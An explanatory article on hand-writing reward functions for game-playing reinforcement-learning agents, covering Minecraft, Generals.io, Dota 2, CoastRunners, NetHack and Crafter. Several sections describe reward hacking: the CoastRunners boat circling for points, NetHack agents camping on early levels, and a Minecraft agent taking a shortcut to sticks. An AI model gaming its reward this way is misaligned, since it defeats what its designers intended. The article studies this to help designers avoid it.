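# Writing reward functions by hand for game-playing agents

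## What a reward function is and what it has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number after each step. Over many attempts, it learns to favor actions that lead to larger totals. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. For a game-playing agent, it is often a short piece of code that a person writes before training begins. If the agent has no prior training, the reward function is its only description of the task.

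Suppose a designer wants an agent that plays Minecraft well. Players start with empty hands in a world made of blocks, chop wood, craft tools and dig for better materials. Playing well could mean surviving the night, building a handsome house or finding diamonds, and the game does not rank these goals. A program cannot compute "well", but it can check many times a second whether a particular item has just entered the player's inventory. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) built its reward from such events. It replaced "well" with the much narrower goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world, and rewarded the agent for each item on the usual route to one. Items near the end of the route earned more, and items that a player needs in bulk earned less apiece. The best agent, which had first learned to imitate human players from online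 video, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its attempts, a task that usually takes proficient humans more than twenty minutes.

### The training loop

At every step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game returns a new observation and a reward. Baker and colleagues trained an agent that took twenty steps a second. Its observation was the screen image, and its action was a combination of key presses and mouse movement. An episode is one run of the game, from a fresh start to an ending or a time limit. Their episodes lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 steps, and training took about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of continuous play.

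An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to each available action. In the standard textbook treatment, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's book on reinforcement learning, these probabilities depend on the current state of the environment. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) let them depend on the whole history of observations and actions. This suits Minecraft better, because a single screen does not show, for example, a furnace that the player left behind a hill. Training changes the policy. The reward function stays outside the agent because it defines the task, and the agent would have no task if it could rewrite the function at will.

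Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Take an episode of three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 4, and let γ be 0.5. The return from the start is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Working backwards is quicker, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it. This gives 4 at the last step, 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the second, and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 at the first. If γ were 1, the return from the start would be 5, the plain sum of the rewards, and if γ were 0, it would be 1, because only the first reward would count.

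The discount factor changes what the designer is asking the agent to do. Baker and colleagues used 0.999, which at twenty steps a second halves the value of a future reward about every 35 seconds. At the start of the episode, the reward for a pickaxe at the ten-minute mark therefore counts for about six millionths of its undiscounted value. The return in the opening minute depends almost entirely on rewards for logs, planks and other early items.

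Leaving out discounting can also cause trouble. One exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement at escaping because quick and slow escapes both have a return of 1. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would give quicker escapes a higher return.

The field's working assumption, the reward hypothesis, is that people can restate any goal they have as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. This holds only under certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out to specify completely. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks there is no suitable Markov reward, meaning one that depends on the current state and not on the history. For example, a Markov reward cannot reward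 a player's first visit to a village and ignore the second unless the state records which villages the player has visited. In a game, the designer can often add that record, and most problems with hand-written rewards have more ordinary causes.

### Reward and loss

Reward is easy to confuse with loss, the quantity that a learning algorithm reduces as it adjusts a neural network. An image classifier's loss measures its error on a fixed set of examples, so a falling loss means the classifier is improving on those examples. Reinforcement learning uses the loss to turn rewards into adjustments to the network, and the value of that loss indicates very little about how well the agent plays.

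OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, part of a free course, gives the simplest version. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm multiplies the logarithm of that action's probability by the return of the whole episode, then averages these products and flips the sign:

loss = −average of [log π(action | observation) × return]

A small gradient descent step on this loss moves the policy in a direction that raises expected return, by giving more weight to actions from high-return episodes. The agent then has to play new episodes, because the formula is valid only for data from the current policy.

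An action that had probability 0.5 contributes 1.39 to the loss in an episode with a return of 2, and 6.93 in an episode with a return of 10, so the better episode has the higher loss. OpenAI also warns that an algorithm that keeps minimising this loss on one batch will usually ruin the policy even as the loss falls, and advises watching only the average return.

A designer can also add terms to the loss that are unrelated to the reward, which leaves the task unchanged. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the policy that had learned to imitate humans. The penalty has nothing to do with diamonds, but when they removed it, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot skills before it had a chance to use them.

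People who ask for "a loss function that captures the goal" do not mean this machinery. The phrase is common in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. On the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for such work, markovial, Pace and Dakara, in *Outer Alignment*, describe the problem of that name as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and then restate it as a question about whether the "loss function" matches the designers' goal. They are using both words for the objective, the standard by which training counts one behaviour as better than another. In reinforcement learning that standard is the reward function together with the return built from it, so somebody who wants a loss that captures good Minecraft play is looking for a reward function. (Whether the trained agent then pursues reward is a separate matter, and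 some researchers argue that it does not.)

### Three demands

*RDA* (2026), a paper on reward design, puts the designer's problem in one line:

R* = the reward function R that maximises S(L(E, R), I)

I is the instruction, what the designer wants. E is the environment, and L is the learning algorithm, which takes the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. S scores how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. This definition is useful because the score depends on the behaviour that training produces, however good the reward function looks on paper.

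A reward function works only if a program can compute the reward, an agent with little skill can learn from it, and the behaviour that maximises it is the behaviour the designer wanted. Meeting any two of these requirements is fairly easy, but meeting all three is harder, as the diamond pickaxe example shows.

Start with a reward of 1 for making the pickaxe and 0 for everything else. The check is trivial to program, and the only way to earn anything is to do what the designer wants. But an unskilled agent never earns it. With ordinary keyboard and mouse control, a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and Baker and colleagues put the chance of a random policy managing this at one half to the power of 60, about one in a billion billion. If every return is zero, the loss formula above multiplies everything by zero and the policy does not move. (Even with rewards for all the items along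 the way, their agent earned almost nothing when it started from scratch.)

Suppose the reward is 1 for each log and 30 for the pickaxe, and the agent can already fell a tree now and then, so the log rewards give it something to learn from. If a practised agent collects a log every ten seconds, ten minutes of chopping earns 60. An agent that stops after ten logs and spends the rest of the episode getting the pickaxe earns 10 + 30 = 40. The best policy under this reward is therefore to chop wood for the whole episode. Without discounting, the designer can fix this by raising the pickaxe reward above 50. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no rewards between the tenth log and the pickaxe, the pickaxe reward would have to be roughly 100,000.

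The designer could also watch the agent play and score its real progress. The scores would closely match the designer's intention, and a beginner agent could learn from them. But no program computes these scores, and nobody could watch an agent play 25 years of Minecraft.

Researchers face the same problem with NetHack, an old text-based dungeon game. Its final goal, Ascension, involves fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that Ascension is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly instead of going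 deeper.

The score in that case is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the outcome they want. The camping is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the intended outcome. The best-known example is a boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners that circled for bonus points and never finished the race. Dharna and colleagues point out that a proxy is often unavoidable, either because the real objective is achieved too rarely to learn from or because nobody can specify it precisely. The first problem occurs in NetHack and the second in much of Minecraft.

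### Games with a winner and open worlds

Chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II have winners, and Atari games keep a score. Leike and colleagues note that researchers like games in large part because this makes progress easy to measure. For chess, the designer can take the reward directly from the rules, giving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent maximises this reward by winning, which is what the designer wants.

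Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that in many Atari games an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, tend to reach high scores. Because the design of such a game pushes players towards its goal, a designer can write a rather poor reward for it without finding out.

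Open worlds give much less of this help. An agent can dig dirt in Minecraft for an hour without any penalty from the game. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft for their competition because people pursue so many different goals in it, and they set tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write by hand. One was to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Code can confirm that the agent has poured out a bucket of water, but there is no variable it can read to tell whether the picture is scenic.

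The difficulty comes from the goal more than from the world, though, so a designer who picks a goal in Minecraft also picks which of the three demands will be hard to meet. Obtaining a diamond happens in the same open world, and Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, class it as unambiguous and easy to verify. It is hard because it can take up to an hour of play through a long chain of tools and materials.

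When nobody can write a rule for the reward, one alternative is to train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements of behaviour. The network then serves as the reward function, so people judge a sample of the play and the network scores the rest.

Agents can also now make some progress without a reward function. Mirror, built by Ryu and colleagues, uses a video model trained on recordings of human play to generate the next moments of a skilled player's screen. A second network learns by practice which keys and mouse movements produce those images. Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and made an acceptable waterfall in 36%, but it never built an animal pen or a village house. In ordinary survival play, it crafted an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes after about 140 hours of game time, compared with 1.7% for Dreamer V3, an earlier agent with a hand-designed reward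 and simplified controls, after the same amount of play. Mirror does not yet mine diamonds when it learns this way. To work towards them, it still relies on a hand-written rule that checks the inventory and the player's health to choose which item to pursue next.

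## Rewarding the win or the game's own score

Before writing any reward code, a designer can check whether the game's own record of wins or points would work as the reward. A reward for winning is hard to exploit, but an unskilled agent may almost never receive it. A score usually gives the agent something to learn from early on, but it may reward something other than playing well.

### How rarely random play succeeds

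An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it gets its first reward by luck. Suppose a win takes N steps in order, and a random player that has completed one step completes the next with probability p before the episode ends. It wins an episode with probability p^N, so its first win takes 1/p^N episodes on average. If p is 0.1, a chain of two steps takes about 100 episodes, a chain of five takes 100,000, and a chain of ten takes 10 billion. At that value of p, a simulator that runs ten times faster lets the agent complete a chain only one step longer in the same average time.

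In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is for picking up a key in the first of 24 rooms. To reach it, the agent has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* calculates the chance of getting the key by multiplying the probabilities of these five stages. According to the 2018 paper of the same title, random play earns a reward in the game about once in half a million steps.

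The designer can reduce the number of attempts by starting episodes just before the last step of the chain, where a random player needs only about 1/p attempts to succeed. Once the agent has learned that step, the designer can start it one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. If every stage took 1/p episodes, the whole chain would take N/p, which for five steps at p = 0.1 is 50 episodes instead of 100,000. Agents need more than one success to learn a step, but even so, this method would take far fewer episodes. The OpenAI researchers used it in Montezuma's Revenge, choosing the starting points from a recording of one successful playthrough and leaving the reward unchanged.

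### Two agents that learned from wins alone

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies across a grid that they can only partly see. The first to capture the other's base, the "general", wins. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else. The agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, and they set the discount factor to 1, so a win counted in full even for the first move.

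After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was superhuman. It came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder, and it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The agent needed help getting started, because the bases on a full-size board are at least 17 steps apart and a random policy rarely captures one. The researchers began with bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages. The agent moved up a stage each time it won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random. Going by the training settings, it also needed about 40 billion turns of play, which was practical because the researchers had written a simulator that runs up to 40 million turns per second on one GPU.

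Straka and colleagues also compared four agents trained on wins and losses alone with four given an extra reward for gaining more army and land than the opponent. After 24 hours, the agents with the extra reward led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, they led by about 90 points and won 65%. By then two of the four pairs were level, while in the other two the agent with the extra reward still led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues suspect that the gap narrows further with longer training, but their comparison stops at 48 hours. Training on wins and losses alone was enough to reach superhuman play, though an extra reward might have achieved it sooner.

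The evidence from Dota 2 is more mixed. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base, and one game takes about 20,000 of the agent's steps. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in 2019, was rewarded during training for things like gold and kills as well as for winning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a small side experiment that rewarded only the result of the game.

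The win-only agent learned to play reasonably well, which surprised the researchers. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. They set random play at 0 on this scale, and a player rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games against each other. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners, but not experienced amateurs, rated about 105. The version that beat the champions rated 254.

The full system trained for ten months on far more hardware, so the reward alone does not explain the whole gap between 155 and 254. A fairer comparison is with a run that had the usual reward and otherwise nearly the same settings. The win-only agent still needed much more play than that run to reach a given rating. It played the opening less well, but it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

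Berner and colleagues changed only one other setting, the discount factor. In the usual run, it was set for planning about three minutes ahead, so a win 45 minutes away counted for about three ten-millionths of its full value. In the win-only run, it was set for planning an hour ahead, so the same win counted for a little under half. A designer who removes the intermediate rewards without changing the discount factor may leave the agent with almost no reward.

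### What self-play contributes

Both agents learned by playing against themselves. The Generals.io agent always played its latest version. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

Self-play matters because the algorithm learns from differences between returns. An untrained agent that faced a champion would lose every game and get −1, so no action would look better than any other. If the agent wins with probability p, the variance of a ±1 reward is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the players are evenly matched and about 0.04 when the agent wins one game in a hundred. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, so the agent keeps winning about half of the games that have a winner, and the results stay informative throughout training.

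However, self-play does not reduce the number of steps needed to win. Two random players in Generals.io mostly wander without finding each other's base, and both get 0 at the 2,048-turn limit, so the agent needed the closer bases as well. Random players may win more easily in Dota 2, because each side's computer-controlled soldiers keep marching on the enemy base whatever the heroes do.

An agent can also learn habits that work only against itself. In earlier work on Generals.io, self-play without extra rewards led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The agent trained with extra rewards won 71.9% of games against the version trained without them. Straka and colleagues avoided this problem while rewarding only wins and losses, so that reward doesn't necessarily cause it.

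### CoastRunners

A single-player game may have no opponent to copy, and the score is the obvious alternative. In CoastRunners, most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

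The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

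The agent circled because of the reward, not because it failed to learn. Suppose finishing the race earns F points in total and ends the scoring, while circling earns r points per lap and each lap takes c seconds. After T seconds, circling has earned rT/c points, which is more than F once T exceeds cF/r. With made-up values of 5,000 points for the full course and 300 points for a ten-second lap, circling overtakes finishing after 167 seconds. In episodes longer than that, the best policy is to circle, and better training makes the agent more likely to find it.

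The scoring rule sets how many points each target is worth, while the level determines how many targets lie within reach of one another and how soon they reappear. If the three targets in the example took a minute to reappear, each lap would effectively last a minute, and circling would need 1,000 seconds to overtake finishing. Racing would then be the best policy in a five-minute episode, even though each target would be worth the same number of points as before.

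Dharna and colleagues think the agent in the real game would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, accordingly count the training environment as part of the task specification, alongside the reward. They also describe the points for targets as reward shaping, meaning intermediate rewards that somebody adds to make a task easier to learn, although those points came with the game. OpenAI could have seen the problem in advance only by looking at the map, because it had not written a faulty rule that a colleague could have caught in review.

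### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack's score proved a misleading way to rank entries in the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge. The competition accepted any program that could play the game, whether trained or written by hand, and received 631 submissions. The organizers ranked entries first by how often they achieved Ascension, the game's final goal, and then by median score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry came close to Ascension, so the score decided the ranking.

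The organisers had some reason to trust the score. High scores generally go with good play, and a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players had an average score of 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

Camping on early levels kept weak characters away from dangerous monsters, but they could easily run out of food there, which probably contributed to the large number of deaths from starvation. Some programs also quit a game after reaching a certain score to save evaluation time. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

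At least some of the camping on NetHack's early levels was a choice by programmers, although people often describe it as something the agents learned. The top three programs were entirely hand-written, and the best neural entry, which mostly stayed on the first level, used a trained network for fighting but hand-written rules for exploring. The programmers knew what winning NetHack involves and could see what the ranking rewarded, so their choice is stronger evidence against the score than a learning agent's mistake would be.

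Arithmetic shows why camping can earn a higher score than descending. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software that the contest used, notes that early in the game the score comes mostly from killing monsters and descending to new levels. Suppose a weak character on the first level earns 1 point per turn and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each turn. It can expect about 1,000 more points. If going downstairs earns a bonus of 50, and the character then earns 3 points per turn with a 1 in 200 chance of dying each turn, it can expect 50 + 3 × 200 = 650 points, so staying upstairs is better.

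A stronger player who survives 500 turns on the lower level can expect 50 + 3 × 500 = 1,550 points there, and should go down. So the same score can be a fair guide for an expert but a bad one for a beginner. Most learning agents start as beginners, and an agent that always stays upstairs doesn't get the practice it needs to make going down worthwhile.

Using the median made the problem worse. Every entry had to play a rotating set of characters, from sturdy Valkyries to fragile Tourists, and the easiest way for a team to raise its median was to keep the fragile ones alive. About one in twenty of the winning program's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, but a few excellent games don't raise the median.

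Later work on NetHack has also treated the score as a poor measure of skill. *MaestroMotif* (2024) tested several score-maximising agents on navigation and interaction tasks, and concluded that a high score does not match what NetHack players value, even when the agent learns by copying an expert. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game-playing tests for language models, replaced the score with a measure of progress based on records of human games. This measure runs from 0% at the start to 100% at Ascension, and depends on the dungeon level and experience level reached.

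### Why scores work better for people

Game makers adjust their scoring over years to guide human players, who already know a good deal before they see a score. Someone who starts CoastRunners sees boats on a starting line and understands that it is a race. The targets make the race more interesting, and the points only have to work for players who already want to finish. Dharna and colleagues explain the difference by a hierarchy of goals. People can treat the points as secondary, whereas an agent that learns from reward alone has no other goal to rank above them.

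A designer who uses a game's own score as the reward gets only the part of the game's instructions that its makers turned into points. The makers had little reason to close scoring loopholes that human players would quickly find boring to exploit.

### When each choice is sound

A reward for winning suits a task where the designer wants the agent to win and does not much mind how. An agent meant to be an enjoyable opponent for a beginner needs a different reward. For a win reward to work, the agent also has to win some episodes and lose others at its current level of skill. A designer can check this with little compute by running a random policy before training. If the policy wins none of 10,000 episodes, its chance of winning is probably below 3 in 10,000, and the designer should consider easier starting positions or, in a two-player game, self-play. Even then, learning from wins alone can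 take much more play, so this reward makes most sense with a fast simulator.

A game's own score is a sound reward if the score is what the designer cares about. This is true for researchers who compare learning algorithms on Atari games. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for these researchers, finding a loophole is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can find high reward. For anyone else, the score is a sound reward only if the highest-scoring way to play also reaches the goal. The designer can check this by looking for points that a player can collect repeatedly, working out how many fit into one episode, and comparing the total with what a player earns by finishing the game. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so a score that worked for one agent needs to be checked again for a stronger one.

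A score that fails this check can still be useful for training if the designer judges the agent by something else. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in NetHack score at each step as the reward, but judges success mainly by the progress measure from *BALROG*. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests record which of the game's achievements an agent has reached, hoping this would steer agents towards Ascension better than the score had.

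## Building a reward from achievements

When wins are too rare and the score rewards the wrong thing, a designer can reward achievements instead. An achievement is a milestone that a program can detect, such as crafting a first pickaxe. The designer has to choose achievements that lead to the goal, then decide how much reward the agent gets for each one and whether it can get that reward more than once.

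### Working backwards from the goal

Baker and colleagues built the reward for their Minecraft agent by working backward from the diamond pickaxe and listing the items a player needs to make one. The recipe takes three diamonds and two sticks, so they listed both. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, so they listed that too. They continued through iron, stone and wood until they reached logs, which a player can collect with bare hands.

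They also estimated how many of each item a human player might gather on the way, and rewarded the agent only up to that number. Much of this estimate comes from the recipes. In Minecraft, a stone pickaxe takes 3 blocks of cobblestone and a furnace takes 8, so they rewarded the agent for up to 11 blocks.

Recipes list only what is necessary, so the researchers added rewards for other items they expected to help. They rewarded coal, which is used to smelt iron and make torches, and torches, which light caves and keep monsters from appearing. They also rewarded up to 8 logs, although the recipes need only 5, because a player who runs out of something can turn spare logs into fuel, sticks or a new crafting table.

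The trained agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed its torches or burned its coal. A full set of coal and torches still earned it as much as an iron pickaxe, because the reward was for obtaining these items, not using them. A designer who wants well-lit caves would have to reward placing torches.

An agent can earn a reward by a route the designer didn't have in mind. When Baker and colleagues trained an agent from scratch, it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires no logs or planks. It earned the reward for sticks this way but never learned to collect logs reliably.

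### Caps, quantities and tiers

The cap on logs stops the agent from chopping wood for the whole episode, because it earns nothing for a ninth log.

A cap alone would still make bulk items too valuable. At 1 point each, the maximum of twenty planks would earn 20 points and a crafting table only 1, so the agent might collect planks and neglect the table. Baker and colleagues therefore divided each item's reward by its cap. Twenty planks then earn 1 point in total, the same as the table.

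They also sorted the items into four tiers, roughly by how late a player gets them. A full set of any wooden or stone item earns 1, any item that requires coal earns 2, any item that requires iron earns 4, and diamonds and the diamond pickaxe earn 8 each.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Reward for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
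| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | 8 for one |

The wooden and stone items add up to 8, coal and torches to 4, and the iron items to 12, so the full set through the iron pickaxe earns 24. Three diamonds and a first diamond pickaxe add 16, for a total of 40. The reward for diamonds and diamond pickaxes has no cap because the researchers wanted the agent to keep producing them.

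If every full set earned 1, the first diamond pickaxe would be worth one fifteenth of the total. The tiers raise that to one fifth. In earlier runs without tiers, the better of two agents only showed signs of learning to smelt iron, while the final agent usually got well past that point. It is unclear how much the tiers helped, because the researchers also changed the learning rate and the penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy.

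### Reading the total

The final agent earned about 25 per episode on average. An agent that usually made an iron pickaxe and then got slightly further could have this average, but so could one that earned 40 in five episodes out of eight and nothing in the others. The success rates for individual items are more informative. The agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%.

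The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. At 8 points each, the pickaxes added only about 0.2 to the average return, less than 1% of it, even though the pickaxe was the item that defined the task. A designer who watched only the return could easily have missed when the agent learned to make one.

Baker and colleagues also gave people ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. These players made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent was at least as good as people at finding diamonds, but after finding them it made the pickaxe only about one time in eight, compared with four in five for people. It had no reason to stop at diamonds, since a pickaxe earned as much reward as three more diamonds. The agent may often have run out of time or found fewer than the three diamonds a pickaxe needs, and it had little practice at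 the last step.

Milestones also show where an agent gets stuck. An agent trained on the same reward, but starting from general imitation of online videos, earned about 13 on average. It learned to mine iron ore and make a furnace, but not to smelt an ingot. An extra round of imitation on videos of the early game was enough to get the final agent past the furnace.

Some gaps between rewards are still long. After making an iron pickaxe, human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond, which is over eight minutes of play. Discounting removes almost all of the diamond's value over that many actions.

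### When one reward makes the next harder to get

Baker and colleagues call their reward "deceptive" in some places, because the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next much harder to earn. In their example, the agent has just made a wooden pickaxe at a crafting table, and the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the table behind. But the agent needs a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so it does better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first.

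Suppose picking up the table takes three seconds, or 60 steps. The delay lowers the discounted value of the cobblestone by about 6%, so the agent loses at most 0.06 points. The stone pickaxe and the furnace, which both require a table, are worth 1 point each, so an agent that can already make them should take the table along. An agent that has never made either experiences only the small loss, so training makes it more likely to leave the table behind.

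The final agent did learn to return to crafting tables it had placed, so the problem could be overcome. But it had seen people play, and an agent without that experience might take much longer to learn this. To find such cases, a designer can check what state the fastest route to each achievement leaves the player in.

### Crafter and first-time rewards

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game that simplifies Minecraft so that researchers can get results in hours. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood and drinking water to defeating a skeleton and collecting a diamond. Some depend on others, as in Minecraft, while the rest are independent. The agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also receives −0.1 for each health point it loses and +0.1 for each one it regains.

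Rewarding only the first unlock caps each achievement at one reward. The agent still has to collect wood many times because tables and tools use it up, but the extra wood is valuable only for what it makes possible. *CLAW* (2026) tests agents on a variant that removes every achievement except collecting wood and gives +1 for each additional piece, so the best policy is to collect as much wood as possible. The variant is designed to measure whether an agent can keep collecting reward over a long episode.

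The agent can't exploit the health reward by getting hurt and healing, because the reward for regaining a health point cancels the penalty for losing it. The maximum health is 9 points, and an agent that dies has a total health reward of -0.9. The health reward over a whole episode therefore never outweighs a single achievement, and rounding the return up to the next whole number gives the number of achievements unlocked.

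First-time rewards require the agent to have some memory, because the same action earns 1 point or nothing depending on whether the agent has already done it. Crafter's screen shows the agent's inventory and health but not its unlocked achievements, so an agent that sees only the current image cannot always tell whether drinking water will earn anything.

### Why Crafter's reward and score disagree

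Apart from health, the expected return in Crafter is the sum of the 22 success rates. Hafner compares agents by a different number, the score, which is based on the geometric mean of those rates:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

Here s_i is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i, and the average covers all 22 achievements. The logarithm makes one percentage point count for much more on achievements the agent rarely unlocks.

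Hafner compares an agent that goes from collecting a diamond in 0% of episodes to 1% with another that goes from collecting wood in 90% to 95%. The diamond improvement adds 0.01 to the expected return, and the wood improvement adds 0.05, five times as much. In the score, the diamond improvement raises the sum of the logarithms by ln(2/1) = 0.693, about 13 times as much as the wood improvement, which raises it by ln(96/91) = 0.053. For an agent with a score of 10, the diamond improvement would raise the score to about 10.35 and the wood improvement to about 10.03.

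The two measures can also rank agents differently. Hafner trained several standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Rainbow had an average return of 5.0 and a score of 4.3%, while PPO had a return of 4.2 and a score of 4.6%. The returns varied a lot between runs, but adding up the success rates also puts Rainbow ahead, with about 5.2 achievements per episode to PPO's 4.6. Rainbow often defeated zombies and planted saplings, and was much better at both than PPO. PPO made more wooden tools and occasionally mined stone and coal, which Rainbow almost never did.

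*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports another possible reversal. After a million steps, an agent guided by a language model had a higher score than DreamerV3 (17.6% against 14.5%) but a slightly lower average reward (11.1 against 11.7). The difference in reward is well within the variation between runs.

Hafner accepts that this is a drawback of the score, because agents that learn from the reward are evaluated on something they optimize only indirectly. An agent with limited capacity may do best by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones. A designer could reward rare achievements more, with weights that match the score. But the weights would have to change as the agent improved, so the same play would earn different rewards at different stages of training. It is simpler to train on one number and also report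 the success rate for each achievement.

Researchers in 2026 still use both kinds of measure. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports the Crafter score after a million steps. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), which tests language-model agents, uses the fraction of the 22 achievements that an agent unlocks in an episode. Like the reward, that fraction ranks the wood improvement in Hafner's example above the other one.

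*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO for 100 billion steps in a fast reimplementation of Crafter, giving the agent symbols instead of images. The agent unlocked almost every achievement in each episode, but still struggled to collect diamonds and to eat a plant, which it has to grow first. A version saved after 10 billion steps collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes, compared with 12% for the human experts in Hafner's study, who had a few hours of practice. That version had trained for 10,000 times the million steps that the original benchmark allows, so its result mainly shows what an agent can learn from the reward with far more practice.

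### Minecraft milestones with equal rewards

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Its reward covers every item in the table above except coal, torches and the diamond pickaxe, which leaves 12. Each item earns +1 once per episode, whatever its tier. The agent also loses 0.01 for each heart of health it loses and earns 0.01 for each one it regains, though the researchers did not check whether this helps.

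The rewards are equal so that the return is easy to interpret. An agent with a return of 11, not counting the small health term, has almost certainly made an iron pickaxe but not found a diamond. Returns from the reward table for the diamond pickaxe can't be interpreted this way, because many combinations of items add up to the same total.

Equal rewards can work here because nearly every item requires earlier ones and gives a reward only once. After an agent has made its iron pickaxe, the diamond is the only item left to earn, so the agent has no easier reward to pursue instead. Reward sizes matter more when the agent has to choose between achievements in a limited time.

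The observation also includes the largest number of each item that the agent has held so far in the episode. The agent can therefore see which milestones it has already reached, information that Crafter's screen does not show.

All ten training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, though a single diamond was enough for a run to count as a success. Three other algorithms trained on the same reward got as far as the iron pickaxe in some cases, but none found a diamond. The game was easier than the one Baker and colleagues used. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke within a few steps, so it didn't have to learn to hold down the attack button. These differences make it impossible to say whether equal rewards or tiers work better.

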